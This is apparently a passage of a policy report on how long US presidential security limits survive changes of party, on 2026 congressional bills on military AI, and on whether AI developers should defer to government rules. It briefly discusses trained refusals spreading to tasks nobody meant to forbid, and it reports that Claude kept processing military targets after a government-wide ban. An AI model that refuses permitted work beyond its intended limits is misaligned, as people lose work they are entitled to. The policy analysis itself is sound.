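President Trump replaced these rules in autumn 2017. The redacted text of the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) still requires near certainty that non-combatants will not be harmed, but it no longer requires the target to pose an imminent threat. Belonging to a terrorist group engaged in hostilities with the United States could be enough to make someone a target. According to the ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents'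 Unchecked License to Kill*, which cites the New York Times, Biden administration officials later discovered that in some countries their predecessors had applied near certainty only to women and children, and a lower standard of "reasonable certainty" to civilian men.

President Biden suspended the 2017 rules on his first day in office and issued interim guidance. On 7 October 2022 he issued permanent rules, the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. They required the President to approve each named target and again applied the near-certainty standard for protecting non-combatants to everyone. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action*, published that month, warned that the limits "may be ephemeral" because the next administration could repeal them.

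On 30 January 2025, ten days after he returned to office, President Trump replaced President Biden's limits on military raids and airstrikes with his own 2017 rules. His spokesman told the Washington Examiner that the administration would not tolerate "Biden-era bureaucracy" that kept troops from doing their job. A senior Pentagon official quoted in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* thought the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but would raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

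Officials could also avoid the rules while they were in force. The 2013 rules did not cover strikes in defence of US or partner forces, and according to Just Security's commentary, the Pentagon under Obama used that exception liberally in Somalia. Siemion reports that President Trump designated parts of Yemen and Somalia as areas of active hostilities early in 2017, so Obama's rules stopped applying there months before Trump replaced them. All three sets of rules also let the President approve strikes that did not meet them.

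The public usually learned what the rules said too late to object. The Obama administration published a summary in 2013 but released the full text only in August 2016, when a lawsuit was about to force it to. The Biden administration released Trump's rules in 2021, after suspending them, and partly declassified its own in 2023 (Kokotakis, 2023).

Congress did not write any of these limits into law, but 50 U.S.C. § 1549 requires the President to report to Congress each year on the legal and policy rules for using force and explain any changes. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), written to meet this requirement, gives the exact date of the 2025 reversal. It also describes strikes on alleged drug traffickers at sea since September 2025, which the President ordered under his own constitutional powers. The White House did not explain whether the reinstated drone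 rules governed those strikes.

### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines can kill people long after a war ends. Most countries have joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans them, but the United States has not. On 27 June 2014, the Obama administration stopped producing and acquiring them and promised to look for a way to join the convention, Just Security reported. That September, it also barred their use outside the Korean Peninsula.

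President Trump cancelled the policy on 31 January 2020, three years into his term. A Pentagon study had found that the restrictions left a "critical capability gap". He also made mines a matter of Pentagon policy instead of presidential directive. The Department of Defense explained that policies for all conventional weapons are the defence secretary's responsibility. The secretary, Mark Esper, then left decisions on using mines to the regional commanders, according to The Washington Times (2020).

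The Biden administration restored the limits on 21 June 2022. In November 2024, President Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, although his policy barred such transfers (Mutalov 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). He approved a second shipment twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. The administration wanted to help Ukraine slow Russia's advance, and Biden did not need anyone's consent to make exceptions to his own policy.

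By 2 December 2025, President Trump had rescinded Biden's policy too. In a memorandum of that date (Department of War, 2025), Hegseth issued an interim policy that set no geographic limits and gave regional commanders authority to use mines. He asked for a permanent policy within 90 days. No permanent policy appears to be public as of 4 December 2026.

One limit has stayed in place through every reversal since 2014. Hegseth's interim policy, like the 2020 one, bans "persistent" mines, which stay live indefinitely. The military's mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. This is stricter in some respects than the Amended Mines Protocol, a treaty that does bind the United States. The Pentagon probably keeps the limit because it hinders commanders little, since mines that stay live can also block their own troops. The geographic limit, which stopped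 commanders from using a weapon they wanted, has been dropped twice.

The campaign behind the 1997 treaty reported in November 2026 that US forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran that March, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Biden's policy covered only anti-personnel mines, so it might not have prevented this.

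### Interrogation

On 22 January 2009, his second full day in office, President Obama signed Executive Order 13491. It closed the CIA's secret prisons and limited interrogators of detainees in armed conflict to the techniques listed in the Army's public field manual. He also told officials not to rely on the legal opinions about interrogation that the Justice Department had issued under President George W. Bush, some of which had approved waterboarding.

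The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 had already banned cruel treatment by any agency, but it applied the field manual only to prisoners in the Pentagon's custody. President Bush signed the act with a statement that he would interpret it consistently with his constitutional authority. In 2008 he vetoed a bill that would have bound the CIA to the manual as well. So for six years after 2009, only Obama's order bound the CIA to the manual.

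The Senate voted 78 to 21 for an amendment by Senators John McCain and Dianne Feinstein that put the limit into statute. It became section 1045 of the defence act for fiscal year 2016, which Obama signed on 25 November 2015. The section applies the manual to all agencies that hold detainees in armed conflicts, except federal law enforcement, and guarantees the Red Cross prompt access to the detainees.

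President Trump had campaigned on bringing back waterboarding. On 25 January 2017, newspapers published a draft order that would have revoked Obama's order and asked for advice on whether to reopen CIA prisons abroad. Trump's press secretary denied that it was a White House document. Trump said in an interview that day that he believed torture worked but would follow the advice of his defence secretary, James Mattis, who opposed it. Trump never signed the draft, and Obama's order does not appear to have been revoked since.

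The statute probably mattered, because revoking the order would no longer have let the CIA use the old techniques. Trump would have had to persuade Congress to repeal section 1045 or claim a constitutional power to ignore it. But Mattis's opposition might have been enough to prevent their return without the law, and many CIA officers had no wish to repeat a programme that had brought them years of investigations.

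The statute also has a weakness, because it ties interrogators to a manual that the Pentagon can revise, much as OpenAI's contract refers to "Department policy" without a date. Congress anticipated this by requiring the defence secretary to review the manual every three years to ensure that its techniques do not involve force or the threat of force, and to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. Referring to a document that can change is less dangerous when the law sets a minimum standard and lets the public see changes in advance.

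### The promise to Europe

The closest parallel to a developer's position is the history of US protections for foreigners' data, because an outsider had to decide whether to trust an American president's promise. Under European law, companies can send personal data abroad freely only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, has decided that the destination protects it adequately. American companies wanted such a decision for the United States, but American intelligence agencies could collect the data once it arrived, and foreigners abroad have little protection under the US Constitution.

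The Commission made its first decision, Safe Harbor, in 2000. After Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of US surveillance in 2013, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28 on 17 January 2014. It required the agencies to extend some privacy protections to foreigners and limited their use of data collected in bulk to six purposes, such as countering terrorism. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, still struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015. In July 2016 the Commission approved a successor, Privacy Shield, relying heavily on Obama's directive.

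President Trump kept the directive throughout his first term. More than 5,000 companies depended on Privacy Shield, and revoking the directive would very likely have ended it. Trump also made a smaller concession to the Commission in January 2019, when he announced a nominee for permanent ombudsperson, the official who handled Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Commission had asked Washington in December 2018 to name one by the end of February.

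The European Court of Justice nevertheless struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020, in a case involving Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner whose complaint had also brought down Safe Harbor. The judges objected that US law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, that the directive gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court, and that the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies. They did not need to find that the agencies had broken their promise, so by their standard the Commission should not have relied on it even while the President was keeping it.

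President Biden tried to meet these objections in Executive Order 14086, which he signed on 7 October 2022. Agencies may collect signals intelligence only when it is necessary and proportionate to a listed objective, and may not do so to suppress dissent. Europeans can complain to an official in the intelligence community and then to a Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies. The attorney general created the court by regulation and appoints its judges, so it is not a court in the ordinary sense.

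The order lets the President add objectives to the list and keep an addition secret if he decides that publishing it would endanger national security. The Commission accepted the arrangement on 10 July 2023 in its Data Privacy Framework decision.

Biden issued his drone rules on the same day he signed this order. The drone rules lasted less than 28 months, while the order is still in force, with no revocation published as of 4 December 2026. Europe's power to stop data transfers gives American companies a reason to defend the order, and nobody outside the government had comparable leverage over drone strikes. This explains the difference better than legal rank, since both documents were presidential limits on security agencies. But they also differ in that the data order was public from the start and the drone rules hindered commanders much more visibly.

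### The privacy oversight board

The Commission's trust also depended on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes. Congress made it independent of the White House in 2007. It has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs three for a quorum. Its members hold security clearances, so they can read classified material that the Commission cannot. Biden's order encouraged the board to review each year how agencies handled Europeans' complaints.

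On 27 January 2025, President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one Republican and no quorum. Two of the three sued. In May a federal judge ruled that their removal was unlawful, but in July the D.C. Circuit suspended his order while it considered the case. As of 4 December 2026, it is unclear whether the board has regained a quorum. The wording of the protections in Biden's order did not change, but without a quorum the board, one of the bodies that checked whether agencies followed them, could no longer issue reports.

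Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had already asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's 2023 decision. He is on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). On 3 September 2025 the court ruled against him. It found the Data Protection Review Court independent enough and held that bulk collection does not need a judge's advance approval if a court can review it afterwards.

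The ruling is of little help in judging conditions since 2025, because the judges assessed whether the Commission's decision was lawful when it was made, in July 2023. The dismissals of January 2025 therefore could not count against it. The judges left it to the Commission to keep monitoring American law and to suspend or amend its decision if protections weakened. *The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Survives an Annulment Challenge*, by the law firm BCLP, also highlights this power. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, describes the framework as politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

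Latombe appealed to the European Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The court's notice, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), lists the United States among the other parties, so an administration that dismissed members of its own oversight board is defending the arrangement in Europe. The court does not appear to have ruled as of 4 December 2026. It struck down both earlier arrangements, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

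A developer that defers to a presidential memorandum is in a weaker position than the Commission. The Commission relied on a published order, with a complaints process it had helped negotiate. Much of the guidance under NSPM-11 may be secret, and the memorandum gives developers no way to complain if officials break it. The Commission can also stop the flow of data if the promise is broken, whereas the White House has told agencies to make sure suppliers cannot switch their systems off.

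Even with these advantages, the Commission has never suspended a data arrangement itself. In 2018 the European Parliament called on it to suspend Privacy Shield, partly because the oversight board lacked a quorum then too, and the Commission declined. A suspension would have hurt European businesses as well as American ones. Privacy Shield and its predecessor, Safe Harbor, ended only because a private citizen complained and an independent court agreed with him. A developer with a large Pentagon contract would have similar reasons to overlook a broken promise, and no court would review its decision to trust the government.

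### How long each version lasted

The table shows how long each limit lasted, to the nearest month, counting up to 4 December 2026 for limits still in force. The last column shows how long each one lasted after a president of the other party took office.

| Limit | In force | Lifespan | Survival under the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, 2013 guidance | May 2013 to autumn 2017 | About 4 years 5 months | About 9 months |
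| Drones, 2017 rules | Autumn 2017 to January 2021 | About 3 years 3 months | Suspended on the first day |
| Drones, interim guidance | January 2021 to October 2022 | 1 year 9 months | Biden replaced it himself |
| Drones, 2022 memorandum | October 2022 to January 2025 | 2 years 4 months | 10 days |
| Drones, 2017 rules reinstated | Since January 2025 | 1 year 10 months so far | Not yet tested |
| Landmines, 2014 policy | June 2014 to January 2020 | 5 years 7 months | 3 years |
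| Landmines, 2020 policy | January 2020 to June 2022 | 2 years 5 months | 1 year 5 months |
| Landmines, 2022 policy | June 2022 to December 2025 at the latest | 3 years 5 months | 10 months at most |
| Landmines, interim policy | Since December 2025 | 1 year so far | Not yet tested |
| Interrogation, executive order | Since January 2009 | 17 years 10 months so far | Kept by Trump |
| Interrogation, statute | Since November 2015 | 11 years so far | Kept by Trump |
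| Foreigners' data, 2014 directive | January 2014 to October 2022 | 8 years 9 months | Trump's whole first term |
| Foreigners' data, 2022 order | Since October 2022 | 4 years 2 months so far | 1 year 10 months so far |

The seven drone and landmine rules that have ended lasted a median of 3 years 3 months. NSM-25 lasted less than 20 months, a shorter time than any of them. But how long a rule lasts depends heavily on the election calendar, and President Biden issued NSM-25 three months before he left office. It lasted more than 16 months under President Trump, longer than Biden's drone or landmine rules did.

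How quickly a new president changes a rule may depend on how much it restricts what he wants to do at the time. President Trump changed the drone rules within days because he wanted to strike terrorist groups sooner. Anti-personnel mines were less urgent, and Obama's landmine policy lasted three years under Trump. AI rules could be easy to overlook for a while and then quickly become an obstacle, as NSM-25's did when the Pentagon decided to put frontier models on its classified networks.

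### What the four cases can prove

Four cases are too few to show how often presidents reverse each other's security directives. The drone, landmine and interrogation rules are famous because presidents fought over them, so they make reversals look more common than they are. Many other directives, such as those on protecting ports, survive because no one objects to them. The cases also come from a period when the two parties disagreed sharply about executive power and the presidency often changed parties. By contrast, a rule issued in 1981 was followed by twelve years of presidents from the same party.

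Research on published executive orders supports some of this. The political scientist Sharece Thrower tracked orders issued since 1937 in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) and found that an order's survival depends on political conditions both when a president issues it and later. There appears to be no comparable count for national security directives, and one would be hard to make because many are classified and a president can drop a secret directive without telling the public.

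Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under President Bush, argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that Obama kept much of Bush's counter-terrorism policy because courts, Congress and the press had already forced Bush to change its most contested parts. On this view, a security policy tends to last once outside institutions have shaped it. The interrogation statute and the data order fit that account better than the drone rules, which the executive branch wrote and revised almost entirely alone.

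The ban on assassination is the longest-lived presidential limit of this kind, and it shows that a rule can last without preventing much. President Ford issued it in 1976, and President Reagan repeated it in Executive Order 12333, where it remains. Government lawyers have since concluded that killing an enemy in war or in self-defence is not assassination, so presidents of both parties have been able to order targeted killings without revoking the ban. Counting revocations would therefore miss some of the ways a limit can fail, and a developer that checked only whether a rule was still in force could miss them too.

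## Attempts to write the limits into law

A later president cannot revoke a statute without Congress. Congress usually legislates on military matters through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets Pentagon policy and has passed every year for more than six decades. The interrogation limits that survived a change of president became law through one of these acts. The AI provisions in recent acts mostly require the Pentagon to write policies and send reports, and none appears to forbid officials from using AI for a particular purpose.

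### What Congress has enacted

The wording of a provision usually shows whether it binds anyone. Congress uses "shall" to impose a duty and "may not" or "shall not" to forbid something. The phrases "it is the policy of the United States" and "it is the sense of Congress" normally introduce a view that no official has to act on.

Congress used the weaker form for nuclear weapons. In the act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, it declared a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An officer could cite the provision when arguing against an automated launch system, but it doesn't prohibit one.

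The binding provisions concern information and planning. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for LawAI, describe the main ones.

| Act for fiscal year | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Brief the defence committees on any change to Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days |
| 2025 | Report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed | Every year through 2029 |
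| 2026 | Notify the committees of any waiver of the directive | Within 30 days |
| 2026 | Report on its policy for advanced AI | 31 January 2027 |
| 2026 | Write a standard framework for assessing its AI models | 1 June 2027 |

President Trump signed the 2026 act on 18 December 2025, after both chambers passed it by wide margins (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Under the act, a waiver requires an unclassified notice that explains the reason, describes the weapon and estimates how long the waiver will last. The Pentagon may add a classified annex. In the earlier example, the committees would learn within a month that the deputy secretary had waived the reviews for the truck-hunting drone, though the Army might already be using it. The Pentagon would not have to tell them if the waiver lasted longer than estimated, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress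 require this.

The assessment framework is the closest thing in statute to the minimum practices of the 2024 Framework. The Pentagon has to set standards for performance, testing and compliance with its ethical principles, but Congress set no thresholds that a model must meet. Congress also required assessments only of "major" systems, which have at least 500 Pentagon users a year. The requirement would cover a chatbot that drafts emails for a whole command but not a model that 60 officers use to choose targets. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish the assessments, and developers will have replaced many of the models by then.

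Congress gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up a steering committee for the report on advanced AI. The report has to propose guardrails that keep people involved in decisions where appropriate and prevent misuse. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget. By the end of June there was no public evidence that the committee existed, although the Pentagon didn't have to announce it.

The 2026 act's clearest prohibition on AI covers certain foreign products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It limits whose AI the government can use but not what the government can use AI for. In the 2023 act, Congress required the director of national intelligence to write policies on how the intelligence agencies acquire and use AI, but it left most of the policies' content to the director.

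### The bills for fiscal year 2027

Members of Congress proposed firmer rules after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Senate Armed Services Committee included some of these rules in its draft of the 2027 act, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The committee's Republican majority accepted language drawn largely from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

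The Senate draft would put the directive's senior reviews and its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would make that phrase more concrete by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the military keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses in an incident repository.

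The draft bans only one use of AI outright, in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would turn the 2025 act's "should not" into a prohibition like the one a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed in 2023. The military could still use AI to choose nuclear targets.

The committee was not trying to stop the Pentagon from buying autonomous weapons, and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee also relied on the operational testing office to check that the weapons work, although the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft does not mention the deputy secretary's power to waive the senior reviews. Pentagon lawyers could argue that Congress adopted the existing process with its exceptions, while critics could argue that Congress left the waiver out deliberately.

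The House draft leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures for identifying who authorised, supervised or could have stopped a use of force. Those procedures would help investigators after a bad strike, but nobody would have to approve the target beforehand. A House Armed Services Committee subcommittee draft also listed a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models rapidly. Neither the Arms Control Association nor Basumallik and colleagues mention a penalty in either chamber's draft for officials who break the rules.

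Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further on 2 June with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would classify several uses of AI as "high-consequence", including recommending targets for lethal strikes, cyber operations that reach beyond the Pentagon's own systems, autonomous weapons, and domestic analysis of individuals. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to approve each application in writing. Before that, the Pentagon would have to test the application under realistic conditions, review its legality, keep logs and give operators a way to shut it off, "as appropriate to the application".

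Gillibrand's bill would cover two uses that Directive 3000.09 does not. The program that recommends 80 targets an hour would need approval even though it is not a weapon. A Pentagon agency's plan to profile a million Americans from purchased location records would very probably need approval too, because the bill defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to map people's habits, movements and associations. But the bill applies only to the Pentagon, so the National Security Agency would have to comply, while the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security would not.

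| | House draft | Senate committee draft | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Autonomous and AI-enabled systems | Autonomous weapons and other military AI | "High-consequence" uses, including target recommendations and domestic analysis of individuals |
| Main rule | Update the Pentagon's policy within a year | Human judgment, senior reviews and testing; no AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Written approval from a senior official |
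| Exceptions | Left to the new policy | Silent on the existing waiver | Late notice to Congress in "extraordinary circumstances" |
| Reporting | Incident reports inside the Pentagon | Incident repository | Notice to Congress 15 days before first use, or within 48 hours after it if the exception applies |

Gillibrand's bill would require notice of the first use of each category of application, so the Pentagon might not have to report a second targeting program if it had already reported a similar one.

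Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a broader definition of autonomous weapons in the *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement, while the definitions in Gillibrand's bill and the directive cover only weapons that both select and engage targets. Schiff's definition would therefore include a weapon that picks out targets for a person to fire at. Read literally, it would also include homing missiles that the military has used for decades, which may make the bill hard to pass.

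Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 4 June, and the committee put substantial parts of it into the Senate draft. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe his aim as keeping people in authority over lethal force. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, made a separate proposal. According to the Arms Control Association, the Democratic senators' own bills give Americans more specific protections from domestic surveillance than the committee's draft does.

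### The negotiations

The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to POGO, a watchdog group that follows Pentagon spending. The Senate's version never reached the floor because a motion to take it up got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats opposed the motion in protest against the Iran war. Negotiators could still work from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft.

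Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three measures restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that negotiators expected to release the full text of the bill within days. As of 4 December 2026, the text does not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether it still includes the rules on military AI.

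Provisions often disappear at this stage, when administrations typically lobby for final changes. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded negotiators to drop an earlier limit on chip sales. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Senate committee's plan for a robotic and autonomous systems command is also in doubt. Outside groups have pushed to keep the limits on military AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, did so in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

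Disputes unrelated to AI could also stop the whole act from passing. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, expects Congress to settle the act together with the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies total spending as the hardest issue, followed by possible new military action against Iran.

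If Congress does not pass the act before 3 January 2027, the bills lapse and the new Congress has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Reed, whose bill shaped the Senate's AI rules, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026).

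President Trump could still veto a bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The annual defence act gives them their best chance, because many Republicans don't want to vote against it. When Trump vetoed the act in December 2020, Congress overrode him within ten days.

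### What a statute adds

A president who wants to end a statute has to persuade Congress to repeal it, and officials below him cannot rewrite it. If Congress put the senior reviews for autonomous weapons into law, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not change or remove them.

A statutory ban would also narrow contracts that permit "any lawful use". If Congress prohibited the Pentagon from profiling Americans with purchased location data, every such contract would immediately exclude that use. The ban would cover suppliers that never asked for a limit and open models that their developers cannot monitor, whereas Anthropic's contract terms could restrict only Claude.

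Congress can strengthen a ban by attaching it to funding. It often writes that none of the funds in an act may pay for a particular activity. Under the Antideficiency Act, an official who knowingly and wilfully breaks such a spending ban commits a crime, although prosecutors appear never to have brought a case. Auditors can trace spending more easily than they can judge whether an officer exercised enough human judgment.

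### Where a statute can still fail

Congress often lets the executive waive its security laws. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, Congress passed a long-debated law on Russia sanctions in September 2026, and President Trump issued a waiver in Moscow's favour before the November elections. A ban on autonomous targeting with a broad waiver for urgent military need might restrict the Pentagon very little in wartime, when officials would most want to use autonomous weapons.

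The executive can also interpret a law in secret. The surveillance act's provision on business records was public, but from 2006 a secret court accepted the government's view that records of nearly all Americans' phone calls were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. Americans learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a court order. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the statute had never authorised the phone records programme. Pentagon lawyers could likewise write a classified opinion on what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, and that standard is vaguer than "relevant".

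The ACLU could bring the New York case only because the leaked order covered its own phone company. Most people under secret surveillance cannot show that it has affected them, as the plaintiffs in *Clapper* found. People harmed abroad face another obstacle, because courts may treat military targeting as a matter for the President and Congress. The D.C. Circuit did so in 2017 when it dismissed a suit by the family of two Yemeni men killed in a US drone strike, even though the family relied on statutes. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke".

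Members of Congress usually cannot sue either. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six legislators who had voted against a law could not challenge it merely because it reduced Congress's power. A whole chamber has a better chance in court, but lawsuits between the branches are slow.

The executive may also disobey the law, as the White House did when it dismissed inspectors general in January 2025. In the defence act for fiscal year 2023, Congress had required presidents to give detailed and case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general, partly because President Trump had removed several in 2020. In its emails to the inspectors, the White House cited only "changing priorities". The inspectors could sue because they had lost their jobs, but nobody suffers a comparable loss when the Pentagon fails to send Congress a report on a weapon.

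The same act made the Pentagon's centre for reducing civilian harm permanent, but the Pentagon moved to close it in 2025. According to War on the Rocks, the administration has since responded to parts of the 2026 act by denying that Congress can limit its power or refusing to comply. The article argues that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements against a disobedient executive. That is too strong as a general rule, since the inspectors won a ruling and Anthropic had the first order against it overturned. It is more accurate for reporting duties, which make up most of what Congress has enacted on military AI.

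Congress's main remedies are hearings, impeachment and control of money. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds many provisions in the Senate draft that restrict officials' travel until they do what Congress has asked. *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the formal version of that draft, includes two limits on travel funds for Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Cutting a travel budget may get a late report delivered, but it would be a weak response to an agency that had used AI to profile a million Americans. Congress would also have to learn of the profiling before it could respond.

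## Arguments for and against relying on government rules

People who want developers to defer to the government mostly argue about who has the right to decide how the state uses AI, while their opponents mostly argue about whether the government will keep its own rules. Both can be right, and several writers think companies should not set limits on the military but trust nothing weaker than a statute to replace those limits.

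### The case for deferring

Officials and scholars have each made parts of this case. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An elected government, not a company, should decide how the state uses force and gathers intelligence.
2. Officials answer to courts, Congress and voters, and company executives don't.
3. Officials know the classified facts and the law that apply to a mission.
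4. If every supplier sets its own limits, some of those limits will fail soldiers in the field.
5. So a developer should drop its own limit wherever a government-side rule covers the use.

Hegseth argues that the government should determine which military uses are lawful, and he objects to "ideological constraints" in commercial models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, makes a more careful version of the argument in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026). He writes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly. He also asks readers who side with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029 whose supplier,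 xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, and he argues that this president should be free to drop xAI.

This shows that the government should have the last word on its own policy, but not that a company must help with everything the policy allows. Rozenshtein doesn't claim that it must. He thinks Anthropic may keep its limits and the Pentagon may buy from someone else. The comparison with aircraft is also weaker than it looks. In the podcast *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal site Lawfare, pointed out that a software buyer gets only a licence, which always comes with the company's terms, and Rozenshtein agreed that such conditions are standard.

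A company's contract limit works as a veto only when the government has no other supplier. That was partly true in early 2026, when the military relied on Claude for classified work, and it is much less true now that the Pentagon has at least eight other suppliers. An "any lawful use" term does not give the decision to voters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* objects that "some men in a room" are setting the terms for AI in warfare, and that is equally true when the company accepts the government's terms.

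David Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but argues in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026) that the public cannot vote out a company's leaders or otherwise hold them to account for the conditions they set. He adds that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about what the administration wanted to do with AI. NSPM-11 rests on the same idea of accountability.

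The strongest reply is that courts and voters rarely get to see what they are supposed to judge. Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, made this argument in a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, filed with their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). Even a plaintiff who establishes standing, which the *Clapper* lawyers could not, can lose because the government argues that the case would expose state secrets. The foundation that runs Wikipedia lost a case against the National Security Agency this way in 2021. Gantt's point about informing voters also counts against the contracts that replaced Anthropic's, since most of their terms are secret.

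The Pentagon argues that operational realities and legal complexity make categorical limits impracticable, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). Rozenshtein gives two examples of what an outsider might get wrong. Intelligence agencies might need AI to analyse public information to find real threats, and autonomous weapons might reduce both civilian and military casualties in some situations.

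But officials and developers know different things. An officer may know a target well but not know how often the model mistakes a tractor for a tank. The ACLU and CDT cite at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified them. The officers knew their cases far better than the software's makers did, yet they trusted a bad match. This argument supports a developer's limit on autonomous weapons only while models remain unreliable. It does little to support a ban on surveillance, where a model that works well is more dangerous than one that doesn't.

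*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) develops the worry about soldiers most fully. It warns of "supplier boundary control", in which a company's policies, updates or withdrawal can narrow what a military can do. For example, an update could change the list of forbidden uses during an operation.

As a remedy, the paper's title proposes a design that lets the military replace one model with another. Guidance on government purchasing already recommends related precautions, such as the right to return to an earlier version and to test a new one before using it. A limit the company states before signing is also much easier to plan around than a sudden withdrawal. If one model may not direct autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can use another for that job.

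The events of 2026 give the argument about soldiers little support. During the Iran war, Claude was, by multiple accounts, the main AI tool at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that Claude kept processing targets after the government-wide ban because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. The President's order threatened the commanders' use of Claude, and Anthropic's limits did not interrupt it.

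Training a model to refuse one task can make it refuse similar tasks that nobody meant to forbid, and an officer may discover this only when the model refuses a request. Testing would catch some of these errors but probably not all, which is a reason to keep trained refusals few and narrow.

### The case against deferring

The opposing argument also has four premises.

1. The executive branch writes the rules, interprets them and polices itself.
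2. It can change them without the developer knowing.
3. Secrecy hides breaches from people who might object.
4. In the worst case, when an official uses AI to seize or entrench power, self-imposed rules fail first.
5. So a developer that defers gives up its limit where the limit would matter most.

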